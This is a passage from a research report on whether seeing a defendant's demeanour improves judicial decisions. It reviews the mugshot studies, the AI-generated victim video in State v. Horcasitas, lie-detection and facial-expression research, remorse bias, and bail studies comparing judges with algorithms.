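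The best-groomed quarter of defendants went to jail 5.5 percentage points less often than the worst-groomed quarter. For heavy faces the gap was 7 points. Both gaps are larger than the one between defendants arrested for violent and non-violent crimes. When Ludwig and Mullainathan controlled for the other visible features, the effect of a heavy face barely changed, but the effect of grooming fell by about half and was only weakly distinguishable from zero. Together the two features explain about 0.6 percent of the variation in judges' decisions, so most of what the mugshot model picked up is still unidentified.

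The best evidence that appearance itself affects decisions comes from an experiment by Ludwig and Mullainathan. They gave artificial mugshots randomly chosen charges and criminal records, altered the grooming or the fullness of the face at random, and asked online participants whom they would jail. The participants chose to jail more of the people with worse records, but also more of those with scruffy or thin faces. Because the faces were paired with charges and records at random, neither poverty nor the seriousness of the case can explain the effect of appearance.

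The effect was modest. If you lined up 100 defendants by their risk of rearrest, looking scruffy had about the same effect as moving up 4 places, and having a thin face about the same as moving up 6. The participants weren't judges, though, and their decisions couldn't send anyone to jail.

People who work in the system don't seem to know about these features. Ludwig and Mullainathan asked 15 staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society what judges base bail decisions on. They talked about criminal records, judges' misunderstandings of the law and the social circumstances behind a record. Race was the only aspect of a defendant's appearance they mentioned. Yet when shown pairs of real mugshots, they guessed whom the judge had jailed about as well as the model did, apparently by noticing different things. The group was small and made 360 guesses. If its members are typical,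 experienced lawyers respond to more in a face than they can describe, and the same may well be true of judges.

### From a mugshot to a live hearing

Demeanour includes appearance, so a mugshot captures part of it: the person's grooming, build and expression when the police took the picture. Ludwig and Mullainathan consider the mugshot a reasonable stand-in for what the judge sees, because the hearing follows soon afterwards. But it doesn't record the defendant's voice or show them looking at the floor, slouching or turning away while someone describes the crime.

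The study is therefore better evidence that appearance affects judges than that behaviour does, but critics of sentencing by machine worry mostly about behaviour. Chief Justice Roberts wrote about the shaking hand and the quivering voice because he thought they showed whether a defendant was sincere, whereas people don't generally take a wide face as a sign of sincerity.

Appearance and behaviour may also be hard to separate in a real courtroom. Someone who looks good may feel more confident or speak better, and the judge may be responding to that. The experiment with artificial faces rules this out for its participants, who saw only a picture and some facts, but not for the judges in Charlotte.

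Bail hearings also give a judge unusually little behaviour to observe, because many last only a few minutes and defendants usually leave the talking to their lawyers. At sentencing, the defendant may speak at length, and the judge has a pre-sentence report to read. A judge who knows that much about someone might pay less attention to their appearance, or a defendant who speaks might give the judge far more to react to. The 20-point gap therefore shouldn't be quoted as an estimate of how much appearance affects sentences.

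Ludwig and Mullainathan suggest a more direct test. In Chicago, some defendants appear by video while everyone else is in the courtroom, and the court has changed the size of the video screens. Varying the size of the screen, or its distance from the judge, could show whether decisions change when the defendant is easier to see. Such a test could cover voice and movement as well as looks.

Whether any of this improves decisions is another matter. Ludwig and Mullainathan tentatively conclude that judges' use of the face mostly reflects error.

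### Why the effect of remorse is hard to isolate

Remorse is the cue people most often have in mind. Judges say it counts, but it is hard to tell how much of its effect comes from a defendant's manner.

Suppose that defendants who seem sorry get shorter sentences. They have probably also pleaded guilty early, and some will have paid back what they stole or started treatment for an addiction. Their apologies may be better worded too. A program could get all of this from documents, so the shorter sentences support the argument that somebody has to see the defendant only if these factors don't fully explain them.

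Asking judges about remorse is more useful for finding out what they count as remorse than how much it changes the sentence. A judge who has already settled on a lenient sentence may mention the defendant's obvious regret to justify it. Interviews can also miss influences on a decision. The staff whom Ludwig and Mullainathan interviewed left out parts of a defendant's appearance that apparently affect bail.

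A convincing experiment would look much like the one with the artificial mugshots. Every judge would receive the same file and hear an actor deliver the same apology, in tears for some judges and in a flat voice for others. Any difference in the average sentence between the two groups would be the effect of manner alone. The mugshot data can't be used to measure that effect, because most of the defendants barely spoke and none was being sentenced.

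### The synthetic victim in *State v. Horcasitas*

One recent sentencing case involved a computer-generated version of the victim's face and voice. In 2021 Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road rage confrontation in Arizona. A court threw out the first jury's verdicts after learning that prosecutors had withheld text messages from Pelkey's phone. A second jury rejected Horcasitas's claim of self-defence and convicted him of manslaughter.

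Ten people spoke in support of Pelkey at the sentencing hearing, according to WBHM's *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him addresses*. His sister, Stacey Wales, also played a video in which an AI-generated likeness of Pelkey spoke words she had written. The likeness first explained that it had been made with AI from his picture and voice. It then told Horcasitas that it believed in forgiveness and that in another life the two of them could have been friends.

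"I loved that AI," said the judge, Todd Lang, in remarks that Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) quotes from the appeal court's opinion. He felt that the forgiveness was genuine and fitted the character he had heard about that day. He also said he hadn't heard Pelkey ask for the maximum sentence. He then gave Horcasitas 10.5 years for manslaughter, when the prosecution had asked for 9 and the defence for 7.

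Press accounts differ on whether 10.5 years was the maximum sentence. Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, says it was, while Law360's *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements* gives the range for manslaughter as 7 to 21 years. Both can be right, because 10.5 years is Arizona's presumptive term, the standard sentence for the crime, and a judge can exceed it only if there are aggravating factors. The prosecution had not alleged any, so according to Bot Mutiny's account of the opinion, 10.5 years was the longest sentence Lang could impose.

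The judge praised the video's message of forgiveness and then gave a longer sentence than the prosecution wanted, so it is odd to say that the video won him over. The forgiveness may have had no effect on the length of the sentence, or the video may have hurt Horcasitas by making his victim, Pelkey, more likeable and the loss seem greater. Horcasitas's trial lawyer, Jason Lamm, had argued that Pelkey started the confrontation. He complained to ABC News, in an interview carried by WOKV, that the court had seen a "kinder, more gentle" Pelkey.

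Horcasitas also received more than two years for endangerment, which the prosecution wanted him to serve after the manslaughter sentence. Lang let him serve both at once, so he faced less total time than the prosecution had requested, as Law360 reports. The outcome can therefore be used to argue that the video made Lang more lenient, because the sentences ran together, or less lenient, because of the 10.5 years.

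On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction, vacated the manslaughter sentence and ordered a new sentencing. Brown (2026) explains in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair* that the judges reviewed the video only for fundamental error, because Horcasitas's lawyer had not objected when it was played. The result is more striking because that test is hard to meet.

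On appeal, Horcasitas argued that such a lifelike figure carried an authority and authenticity that affected the judge psychologically. The prosecution replied that the video was reliable because Wales had been close to Pelkey, her brother, and believed he would have said these things, and because they were consistent with a statement Pelkey had written, which his brother read in court. The prosecution and the victim's family also argued that the video was clearly credited to Wales and no different from other videos that families show, according to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026).

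The appeal judges compared the AI video with photographs from an earlier Arizona case, *State v. Rose*, that showed a murdered police officer's children at his grave. The Arizona Supreme Court had allowed those photographs, though it thought they came close to being unfair. The appeal judges held that the video was unfair. The photographs recorded something that happened, while the video showed what Wales imagined her brother would say. The judges did not object to real footage of Pelkey that she had included.

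The judges were mainly concerned about who seemed to be speaking. When a sister tells a judge that her brother would have forgiven his killer, the judge knows this is her belief and can allow for it. The court wrote that the video "erases the interpretive distance" between what the family believed and what the victim thought. The figure in the video also told the court it was a true representation of him. Admitting that the video was artificial did not solve this, and the judges wrote that "no disclaimer could cure that error".

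Victim statements exist partly to give the judge a glimpse of the life that the defendant ended. Libertarian Guide's *Should a Killer’s Victim Be Able to “Speak” at a Sentencing* argues, by contrast, that an AI video is another way of doing this and is not far removed from technologies that courts already accept. That argument works reasonably well for showing what Pelkey looked and sounded like, but much less well for forgiveness, because a better picture of a dead man can't show whether he forgives his killer.

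The court admitted that it could not tell from the record exactly how the video had factored into the sentence, but based on Lang's own comments it had no doubt that the video "played a role". Those comments are a reasonable basis for a legal finding of unfairness, but they don't show how many months the video added or removed, if any. Wales thinks that the coverage is unfair to Lang. She told Gault that Lang spoke for about half an hour and mentioned the video once, although he refers to it several times in the excerpt in the opinion.

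The case does show that a judge can know that a face and voice are artificial and still respond to them as evidence of a state of mind. Lang called the forgiveness genuine minutes after the figure in the video had said it was made with AI. He may have meant only that the message matched the man the witnesses had described, in which case their testimony persuaded him and the video merely expressed it well. But that reading does not easily explain why he singled out the video for praise. Wales has said that she meant to sway Lang.

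The new hearing will roughly test how much the face and voice added. Wales says she is prepared to read the same words herself, and Gault reports that Lang will again pass sentence. If he imposes 10.5 years again, the video may have made little difference to the manslaughter sentence. The test will be imperfect because he has already seen the video and now knows what the appeal court thought of his reaction. As of early October 2026, the court had not set a date.

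## How well can a judge read remorse or state of mind from demeanour?

Suppose a defendant's voice shakes as he apologises, and the judge takes six months off the sentence. The judge has inferred from the shaking voice that the man feels remorse, and from the remorse that he is less to blame or less likely to do it again. Either inference can be wrong. His voice may shake from fear or illness, or because he is ashamed of himself rather than sorry for what he did. The difference between shame and remorse matters because some kinds of shame are associated with more crime later.

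Remorse is a weak basis for predicting future conduct, even when the judge has identified it correctly, because there is little evidence that remorseful people reoffend less. A judge who would reduce the sentence for remorse in itself doesn't need that evidence, but still has to be able to tell whether the defendant is remorseful.

Remorse is hard to see in a defendant's demeanour. *So You're Sorry?*, for which researchers interviewed 23 criminal judges, discusses a definition by the scholars Proeve and Tudor that combines distress, personal responsibility, moral wrong, regret and restitution. Only the distress is easy to see. A defendant accepts responsibility in words, and a receipt shows whether he has paid the money back. Courts still look for physical signs of remorse, but *So You're Sorry?* describes the courts as inconsistent and subjective about what those signs are.

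The law professor Susan Bandes makes a similar complaint in a chapter abstract in the American Judges Association's *Remorse & Judging* (2020). She writes that judges rely on body language and allocution, and apply unstated rules about what counts as remorse. In an earlier article, *Remorse, Demeanor, and the Consequences of Misinterpretation* (2014), she asked whether anyone can accurately evaluate remorse in a courtroom.

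### Telling lies from truth

Researchers can't check who is truly sorry, so the nearest well-measured substitute is experiments on lie detection, where they know who is lying because they arrange for people to lie or tell the truth. These experiments are relevant because an apology is a claim about the speaker's feelings, which may be false.

Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled 206 published and unpublished reports in which 24,483 people tried to spot lies without special training or equipment. In a typical experiment, about 40 people judged 16 strangers who each spoke for just under a minute. On average they were right 54 percent of the time, where chance would give 50 percent. They recognised 61 percent of the true statements but 47 percent of the lies, because people tend to believe what they hear.

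In 19 of the studies, people whose jobs expose them to lies, such as police officers, judges and psychiatrists, were about as accurate as other people assessing the same statements. Across the wider set of studies, the professionals were somewhat more suspicious. Aamodt and Custer (2006), in *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?*, reviewed 108 studies and also found that police officers, judges and psychologists were no more accurate than other people. Neither experience nor confidence was significantly related to accuracy, so a judge's certainty that a defendant is faking is not good evidence that the judge is right.

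In a later analysis, Bond and DePaulo looked for a few people gifted at detecting lies who might be masked by the average, and found no sign of them. The best individual score was about 75 percent, no higher than the luckiest guesser would have reached, according to Science News' *Lie defectives*.

For sentencing from a file, the most useful comparison is between different ways of presenting the same statement. People who watched the speaker without sound were right 50.5 percent of the time, which is close to chance. People who only heard the speaker were right 53 percent of the time, and people who both saw and heard the speaker were right 54 percent of the time. In experiments that compared formats directly, people who read a transcript did better than people who watched silent video, and not detectably worse than people who saw and heard the speaker. There are few transcript comparisons,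 but they suggest that people get most of the little they can detect from the words.

However, people who read transcripts were less inclined to believe the speaker than people who watched and listened. A judge who worked from transcripts might therefore be harder on honest and dishonest defendants alike, without being any better at telling them apart.

Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail*, discuss two explanations for these results. Either people look for the wrong signs, or liars give off very few. The first has some merit. Chief Justice Roberts's example of a brief break in eye contact fits a belief that Levine (2018) reports worldwide, that liars avoid your gaze. But the second explanation seems more important. When researchers pooled studies of 158 behaviours that might give a liar away, most had no link with lying and the rest generally had a weak one. If that is right,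 training judges to read body language would not help much.

Defendants are also in a bad position to look honest. Bond and DePaulo compared studies in which speakers had a special reason to want to be believed with studies in which they had none. Viewers of silent video accepted 47 percent of statements from speakers who had such a reason and 54 percent from those who didn't. They attribute this to people expecting liars to look tormented, when someone afraid of being disbelieved looks tormented whether or not they are lying. A defendant about to learn how long they will spend in prison has strong reason to be afraid of that.

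### What 54 percent is worth

Suppose 200 defendants apologise but only half of them mean it, and the judge is as good at telling the difference as the average participant in these experiments.

| | Judge believes the apology | Judge doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 100 who mean it | 61 | 39 |
| 100 who are pretending | 53 | 47 |

The judge believes 114 people, of whom 61 (about 54 percent) are sincere. The judge disbelieves 86, of whom 47 (about 55 percent) are pretending. If the judge gives credit to everyone who seems sincere, 53 pretenders get it and 39 sincere people don't.

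Bayes' rule gives the general version. It says how far a piece of evidence should change someone's mind:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if he is sincere ÷ chance of it if he isn't)

If a cue is right 54 percent of the time in both directions, the ratio in brackets is 0.54 ÷ 0.46, or about 1.17. A judge who starts at even odds, 1 to 1, should move to 1.17 to 1, which is a probability of 54 percent. Reaching 90 percent would take about 14 independent cues, all pointing the same way. A judge can't reach it by counting the voice, the hands and the eyes as separate cues, because 54 percent is roughly how accurate people are when they use all of them together.

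Most of the experiments used equal numbers of lies and truths, which made the starting odds even. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025), a reanalysis of Bond and DePaulo's data, examines the effects of that choice. Nobody knows what share of apologies in court are sincere. But suppose the file shows that a defendant confessed at once and repaid the victim before anyone asked, and that this makes his apology 80 percent likely to be sincere, or odds of 4 to 1. If the judge then watches him and concludes that he is faking, the odds should fall to about 3.4 to 1, or 77 percent, so the judge should still think he is probably sincere.

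The effect on a forecast of reoffending is even smaller. Suppose, generously, that 30 percent of remorseful defendants reoffend, against 50 percent of the rest (both figures are invented). A judge who thinks a defendant is as likely to be remorseful as not should put the risk at 40 percent before the apology, and at about 39 percent after an apology that seems sincere.

### Does a face show what someone feels?

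A judge might object that everyone recognises sadness or fear in faces every day, and that this is different from catching liars. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the research on how well people recognise anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise from faces.

To infer sadness from a frown, you need to know how often people frown when they are sad and how often they frown when they aren't. A pooled analysis of 47 studies with about 3,600 participants found that people made the face the standard theory predicts for an emotion on about 19 percent of the occasions when they felt it. The second rate is mostly unknown, because few studies report how often the face appears without the feeling. Bayes' rule requires both rates, so it usually can't be used to calculate how strongly a frown indicates sadness.

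Psychologists have long taken a smile that wrinkles the corners of the eyes as the mark of real happiness. When researchers filmed judo fighters at the moment of winning, they saw this smile on 8 of 55 faces, and all 8 fighters were interacting with someone at the time. People match the textbook expression of an emotion much better when an experimenter asks them to pose it. If remorse works the same way, a defendant who looks exactly as a sorry person should look may be more likely to be acting.

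Northeastern University's *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements–and neither can AI* describes an analysis in which actors showed the same emotion in many different ways and used similar faces for different emotions.

Psychologists disagree about whether emotions reliably occur with their predicted facial expressions. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, found an average co-occurrence of 0.13 between an emotion and its complete predicted expression, and of 0.23 when they also counted partial expressions. The correlation between the strength of the feeling and the strength of the expression was 0.30. They concluded that the two do not reliably go together. Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, replied that the same data show a substantial link, larger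 than 76 percent of the pooled effects reported in personality and social psychology.

Both sides can be right, because they are answering different questions. For a psychologist asking whether feelings affect faces, a correlation of 0.30 is good evidence that they do. But it leaves 91 percent of the variation unexplained, which should bother a judge with one defendant to sentence. The same is true of lie detection. Bond and DePaulo point out that people's ability to spot lies is a larger effect than about 60 percent of those studied in social psychology, yet people are still right just 54 times in 100.

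Remorse isn't one of the six emotions that most research on facial expressions covers. Barrett and colleagues mention a database search that returned over 700 entries on facial expressions of those six and fewer than 70 for a list that included guilt and shame. Courts that look for remorse in a defendant's face are therefore relying on expressions that have been studied much less.

### Who gets misread

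Some people are easier to misread than others, which an average accuracy figure doesn't show. Greberman and Berryessa (2025) observe that how people show remorse varies with their culture, education, personality and mental health. A judge who expects remorse to look one way will be least accurate with defendants who don't fit that expectation.

Culture affects how people read even expressions that seem obvious. Europeans and Americans generally read a wide-eyed, gasping face as fear, but Barrett and colleagues report that Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea read it as anger or a threat. A quick raise of the eyebrows is a friendly greeting in some countries but rude between adults in Japan. *Emotion perception in the courtroom*, a page on the website for Barrett's book *How Emotions Are Made*, suggests that such a misunderstanding may have contributed to one defendant's death sentence.

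The same page gives the hypothetical example of a defendant with an intellectual disability who smiles throughout his murder trial because he thinks smiling is friendly and wants the jurors to like him. In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court exempted people with intellectual disabilities from the death penalty, partly because their demeanour may give an "unwarranted impression of lack of remorse".

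A judge may misread an autistic person's flat voice, unusual gaze or rehearsed-sounding apology. 1cademy's *Presentations of remorse* (2026), a brief entry on a study-notes site, summarises research suggesting that non-autistic people may judge autistic people unfairly for showing remorse differently, and that teaching the public about autism might help. This is weak evidence about judges. The argument about trauma rests mainly on clinical knowledge. Emotional numbness is a recognised symptom of post-traumatic stress, and a numb person describing a terrible act can easily look cold.

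Berryessa, a criminologist at Rutgers University, uses the term "remorse bias" for the tendency to dismiss real remorse as fake because of expectations about how it should look or who is capable of it. In her review in the *Annual Review of Law and Social Science*, she reports that recent empirical work links this bias to worse outcomes for some defendants, especially those who face common stereotypes or whose backgrounds are very different from those of the people judging them. Race, drug use and criminal history are among the factors that influence how people read remorse, according to the Rutgers School of Criminal Justice's *New Research Examines “Remorse Bias” in Legal Decision-Making* (2026).

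Criminal history differs from the other factors in that list because a long record has usually raised the recommended sentence already. If it also makes the judge doubt the apology, the record counts against the defendant twice, and the second time it looks like a judgement of his demeanour.

In *Remorse Bias*, Hanan (2018) starts from research showing that people unconsciously associate African Americans with crime, and considers whether judges are therefore likely to find Black defendants' remorse insincere. The inference is reasonable, but it isn't a direct test. An experiment that varied only the race of the actor apologising could give stronger evidence.

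### The man on 800 milligrams

Medication can change a defendant's demeanour without changing how he feels about what he did. In *Riggins v. Nevada* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of David Riggins, who had stabbed a man to death in Las Vegas. Riggins told a jail psychiatrist that he was hearing voices, and by the time of his trial he was taking 800 milligrams a day of the antipsychotic drug Mellaril, which one psychiatrist testified was enough to "tranquilize an elephant".

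Riggins planned to argue that he had been insane, and he asked the trial judge to let him stop taking the drug so that the jury could see his true mental state. The judge refused. The jury convicted him and sentenced him to death.

The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because Nevada had forced the drug on him without showing that it needed to. The majority thought that side effects might have altered his appearance, his testimony and his ability to follow the trial. An expert had been able to tell the jury how the drug affected his demeanour. Even if that testimony let the jurors assess his demeanour fairly, the majority held that it was not enough, because it could not repair any damage to what he said or understood.

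Justice Anthony Kennedy, in a separate opinion agreeing with the result, was more concerned with how Riggins looked. Drugs of this type can cause tremors, slow a person's speech and limit their facial expressions. Kennedy compared the state's use of them to tampering with evidence. Barrett and colleagues quote his view that reading a defendant helps the court "know the heart and mind of the offender".

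At the hearing in the U.S. Supreme Court, Riggins's lawyer said Riggins had meant to offer his mental illness and any remorse he showed as reasons for sparing his life. A heavily sedated man may be unable to show remorse. The majority did not decide whether that made the death sentence unfair, because Riggins had not raised the point in time.

Kennedy's argument holds even if jurors are bad at reading faces, because a blank expression can lead to a death sentence as long as the jury believes it means something. The case is therefore strong evidence that courts care about demeanour, but it doesn't show whether they interpret it well.

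### In defence of watching the defendant

The laboratory findings may underestimate judges. Most participants saw a stranger for under a minute, knew nothing about them, had to answer on the spot and gained nothing by being right. A sentencing judge may have read thirty pages about the defendant, can ask questions and can think about the answers overnight. Bond and DePaulo raise several of these objections. They note that people who discover a lie in ordinary life usually do so days or months later, from physical evidence or from someone else, and seldom from the liar's behaviour at the time.

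Familiarity with the speaker helps a little. In experiments, people who had already been exposed to the speaker were right 56 percent of the time, against 52 percent for people who hadn't. Barrett and colleagues argue that what a facial expression means depends on the situation, so a judge who knows the situation should also do better than someone looking at a photograph.

The idea that being in the room helps has less support. In controlled comparisons, people who talked to the speaker were no more accurate at detecting lies than people who watched the conversation, and they were more trusting. Bond and DePaulo say that accuracy has stayed within a few points of 50 percent even with more serious material, including murderers' lies and statements from interrogations. Judges also have little chance to learn from their mistakes, because nobody later tells them which apologies were fake.

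I think the best part of the defence is that a judge can ask questions, but this isn't really a defence of reading demeanour. If a man says he thinks about his victim every day, and the judge asks what he has done to make amends, his failure to answer is just as useful in a transcript. But somebody has to ask the question, and a program that only receives a finished file can't.

### What the experts write down

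A court can also learn about a defendant's state of mind from a psychiatrist or psychologist, who can interview him for hours, give him tests, read his medical records and talk to his family. This assessment can establish that he is psychotic, has an intellectual disability or takes a drug that flattens his expression. The clinician may testify in person, but at sentencing the judge usually receives the findings in a written report.

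That weakens the claim that only a judge who meets the defendant can take his state of mind into account. The judge learns about the illness by reading the report, as a program could. A judge who doesn't know about the Mellaril sees a man who doesn't seem to care, so the judge may even need the report to correct the impression from the meeting.

Someone still has to meet the defendant, but it can be the clinician. Psychologists are no better than students at spotting lies, so the value of the clinician's report probably comes from the tests, the records and the time spent on the assessment rather than from any skill at judging sincerity.

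Experts also disagree about a defendant's state of mind. Of the three psychiatrists who examined Riggins before his trial, two found him fit to stand trial and one did not. They and the jail psychiatrist also disagreed about what would happen without the drug. One guessed that his behaviour would not noticeably change, while another predicted in a written report that he would probably become psychotic and "extremely difficult to manage". A court has to choose between such opinions, and the judge could not have told which was right by glancing at the sedated man at the defence table.

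Judges who have both the report and the defendant in front of them may still put the two together incorrectly. The judges interviewed for *Judging Remorse* disagreed about how mental illness affects remorse, and many had only a rough understanding of psychiatric disorders. The article recommends that judges give remorse, and especially its absence, much less weight than they do now.

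## Does what only the judge sees make decisions better?

Experiments on lie detection and facial expressions suggest that judges learn little from watching a defendant, but most of those experiments used short statements by strangers. Another approach is to study the outcomes of judges' decisions rather than how judges read people. If judges have useful information that a program lacks, their decisions should turn out better than the program's when the two disagree.

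Most studies of this question use bail decisions. In this research, "misconduct" means a missed court date or a new arrest before trial.

### Ten people detained on an impression

Suppose a program recommends release for 100 defendants, each with a 20 percent risk of misconduct. The judge releases 90 but detains the other ten because of how they came across in court. How much misconduct this prevents depends on how well the judge's impressions predict it.

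| The judge's impression | Misconduct the ten would have committed | Misconduct among the 90 released | Rate among the released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 2 | 18 | 20.0% |
| Informative | 5 | 15 | 16.7% |
| Misleading | 0 | 20 | 22.2% |

If the impression was noise, the judge in effect chose the ten people at random. Two of them would have missed court or been arrested, and jailing the other eight prevents nothing. Misconduct falls from 20 cases to 18, but only because fewer people are free. If the impression was informative, jailing ten people prevents five cases. A judge who mistakes nervousness for danger could also do worse than chance, by jailing the ten people least likely to miss court or be arrested.

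A fair test therefore compares the judge and the program at the same release rate. Otherwise a strict judge would look perceptive just for jailing more people. The test also needs many cases, because with 90 people the difference between 15 and 18 could easily be due to chance.

### The outcomes nobody sees

No court could fill in the table's second column, because nobody finds out what the ten detained people would have done if released. This is called the selective-labels problem. The "label" is the outcome, and the judge's decision determines whose outcome can be recorded.

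The gap matters because the argument is about the people it leaves out. Suppose judges release 19-year-olds only when a parent has come to court, but the data don't record whether a parent came. The 19-year-olds who are released behave well, so a program trained on their cases rates all 19-year-olds as safe, including those whose parents stayed away. The judges then look too harsh, even though they were using information the program didn't have.

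Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 bail judges in a large American city where judges receive an algorithmic recommendation. How the judges compare with the algorithm depends on how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, which cannot be observed. Under the extreme assumptions that all of them would have behaved perfectly, or that all would have misbehaved, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0 to 98 percent.

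The usual way round this is to compare judges in courts that assign cases more or less at random. These judges face similar groups of defendants, so the behaviour of those a lenient judge releases indicates what a stricter judge's detainees might have done if released.

Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, of whom 18 commit misconduct, and a stricter judge releases 80 of a similar 100, of whom 15 do. Researchers can use the program to pick the ten defendants with the highest risk scores from the lenient judge's 90. If six of those ten committed misconduct, jailing all ten would have left 80 people free and 12 cases of misconduct. The program would then match the stricter judge's release rate with three fewer cases. Researchers don't have to guess what jailed defendants would have done, because the comparison only counts misconduct by people who were actually released.

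Random assignment doesn't help with the omitted payoff problem, which arises when a judge pursues aims that the program doesn't account for. Bail decisions have this problem too, though to a lesser degree than sentencing.

### Judges against a copy of themselves

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used bail decisions from New York City and the near-random assignment of cases to judges there. Much of the later research builds on their study. Their program forecast failure to appear in court. That was the only legal basis for the release decision in non-felony cases, according to a digest of the same title by the Bureau of Justice Assistance, an office of the U.S. Justice Department.

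According to the simulation, following the program could have cut crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or jailing by up to 41.9 percent without more crime. "Crime" here mainly means missing court, because that is what the program forecast. Racial disparities also fell in the simulation.

That result alone is weak evidence about whether seeing a defendant's demeanour helps or harms a judge's decisions. A judge who ignores demeanour can still make worse decisions than a program by misreading the criminal record, which is available to both.

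In a more direct test, Kleinberg and colleagues built a second program that predicted the judge's decision instead of the defendant's behaviour. It reproduced how judges usually responded to the recorded facts and left out whatever made them treat defendants with the same file differently. The program made better decisions than the judges did.

A judge might release nine out of ten first-time shoplifters and jail the tenth for a reason that isn't in the file. A copy of the judge that uses only the file treats all ten alike. If the judge usually had a good reason for such exceptions, ignoring them should make the results worse, but in New York it improved them.

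The harm from the judges' inconsistency (ε) therefore outweighed the benefit of any useful information they had beyond the file (U), though U may still have had some value. The exceptions could reflect the judge's mood, a good defence lawyer or the defendant's appearance, and the comparison doesn't separate these influences. The Bureau of Justice Assistance gives demeanour as an example of what may sway judges beyond the basic facts of a case, but the study didn't measure demeanour separately.

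### Mistakes that no aim could excuse

Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, developed a statistical test that makes it harder to defend the judges by arguing that they were pursuing some other aim.

The idea is to give the judge as much freedom as possible and see whether the decisions still contradict each other. Take defendants of the same race who face similarly serious charges, and let the judge tolerate any level of risk within that group. Call the highest acceptable risk t. A judge whose predictions are right on average should then satisfy

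failure rate of any type of released defendant ≤ t ≤ failure rate of any type of jailed defendant

Here "failure" means missing court, and the "types" differ in facts that bear only on risk, such as earlier missed court dates. Suppose 40 percent of the released defendants who had missed court before miss it again, and the same judge also jails people with no such history. Suppose too that the records of more lenient judges show that at most 25 percent of those jailed people would have missed court. No value of t fits both numbers, so the judge has misjudged somebody's risk, whatever the judge was trying to achieve.

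The inequality applies to the groups after the judge has sorted people using everything available, including their faces, so an impression of the defendant can't justify the judge's decisions here.

Rambachan applied the test to New York City and estimated that at least 20 percent of judges make systematic mistakes of this kind. The data covered 758,027 decisions, according to Courthouse News. The estimate is a minimum because the test detects only decisions that contradict each other.

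It also leaves open whether a program should replace the judges who fail. Rambachan, quoted in The Jerusalem Post, says the answer depends on how a judge's systematic mistakes compare with "any useful private information" the judge has. A judge could misread criminal records and still be good at spotting information the program lacks.

### When judges override the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues tested that possibility most directly, because the judges they studied saw the algorithm's recommendation and could reject it. The data cover 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm added up points for facts such as age at first arrest, earlier convictions and pending charges, much like the invented risk table earlier in this report. Judges overrode its recommendation in 18 percent of cases. They jailed 12 percent of the people it recommended releasing and released 54 percent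 of those it recommended detaining.

For each judge, the researchers calculated

Δ = misconduct rate among the people the judge released − misconduct rate if the algorithm had released the same number

A judge who prefers to release more defendants than the algorithm's designers did, but ranks them by risk in the same order as the algorithm, has a Δ of zero. A positive Δ means the judge's ranking was worse than the algorithm's.

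The second term depends on how the people whom the judges jailed would have behaved if released. To estimate it, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among those released, then extended the line to an imaginary judge who releases everyone. Repeating this for defendants below each score cutoff gave the algorithm's expected results at every release rate. The method assumes that the line stays roughly straight beyond the most lenient judges. Several judges were very lenient, so the line didn't have to extend far, and other ways of drawing it gave similar results.

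About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average their overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Angelova and colleagues' published version of the article has the same 90 percent figure.

Around 69 percent of the judges did worse than if they had released the same share of defendants at random, as in the bottom row of the invented table. That figure is much less certain, with a margin of error from roughly 42 to 97 percent, so it is safer to say that many judges did no better than chance than that most did worse.

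Among the defendants whom judges released, 15.9 percent committed misconduct. The estimated rate for all defendants, jailed and released together, was 14.7 percent. If both figures are right, the jailed defendants posed less risk on average than the released ones. But the gap is small enough to be due to chance, and bail may explain part of it. The researchers count anyone who couldn't pay bail as detained, even though the judge may have expected the defendant to pay.

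The judges might have had other priorities, such as preventing violence even if more defendants missed court dates. Angelova and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis counting only missed court dates, then only new arrests, then only violent ones, and finally weighting each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. With the weighted measure, 91 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm. The weaker judges were not giving up accuracy for racial fairness either, since the judges who were more accurate than the algorithm tended to be fairer too.

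The 90 percent here and Rambachan's 20 percent are compatible because the studies used different tests. Rambachan counted judges whose decisions no plausible aim could justify. Angelova and colleagues took the legal aim as given and counted judges who did worse than a particular algorithm, which is a much harder standard to meet.

### What the better judges used

The remaining 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm, so overriding a program can improve on its decisions. Luck doesn't fully explain the difference between judges, since those who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for statistical noise.

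These judges are hard to identify in advance. Experience, a law degree, a career as a prosecutor and political party each made no detectable difference, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. The estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to label any one of them reliably, so a court couldn't easily use this method to decide who should keep the power to override. In what follows, the "better group" means the judges more likely to have beaten the algorithm, though some of them may not have.

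The better and weaker judges treated the algorithm's inputs in almost the same way, and overrode it about as often and at the same levels of risk. To look for other differences, Angelova and colleagues built models that predicted the judges' usual decisions, as Kleinberg and colleagues had in New York. The weaker judges again did worse than their models. The better judges did better than theirs, so their departures from their usual decisions were on balance good ones. The New York average may well include a similar minority of judges who did better than their models.

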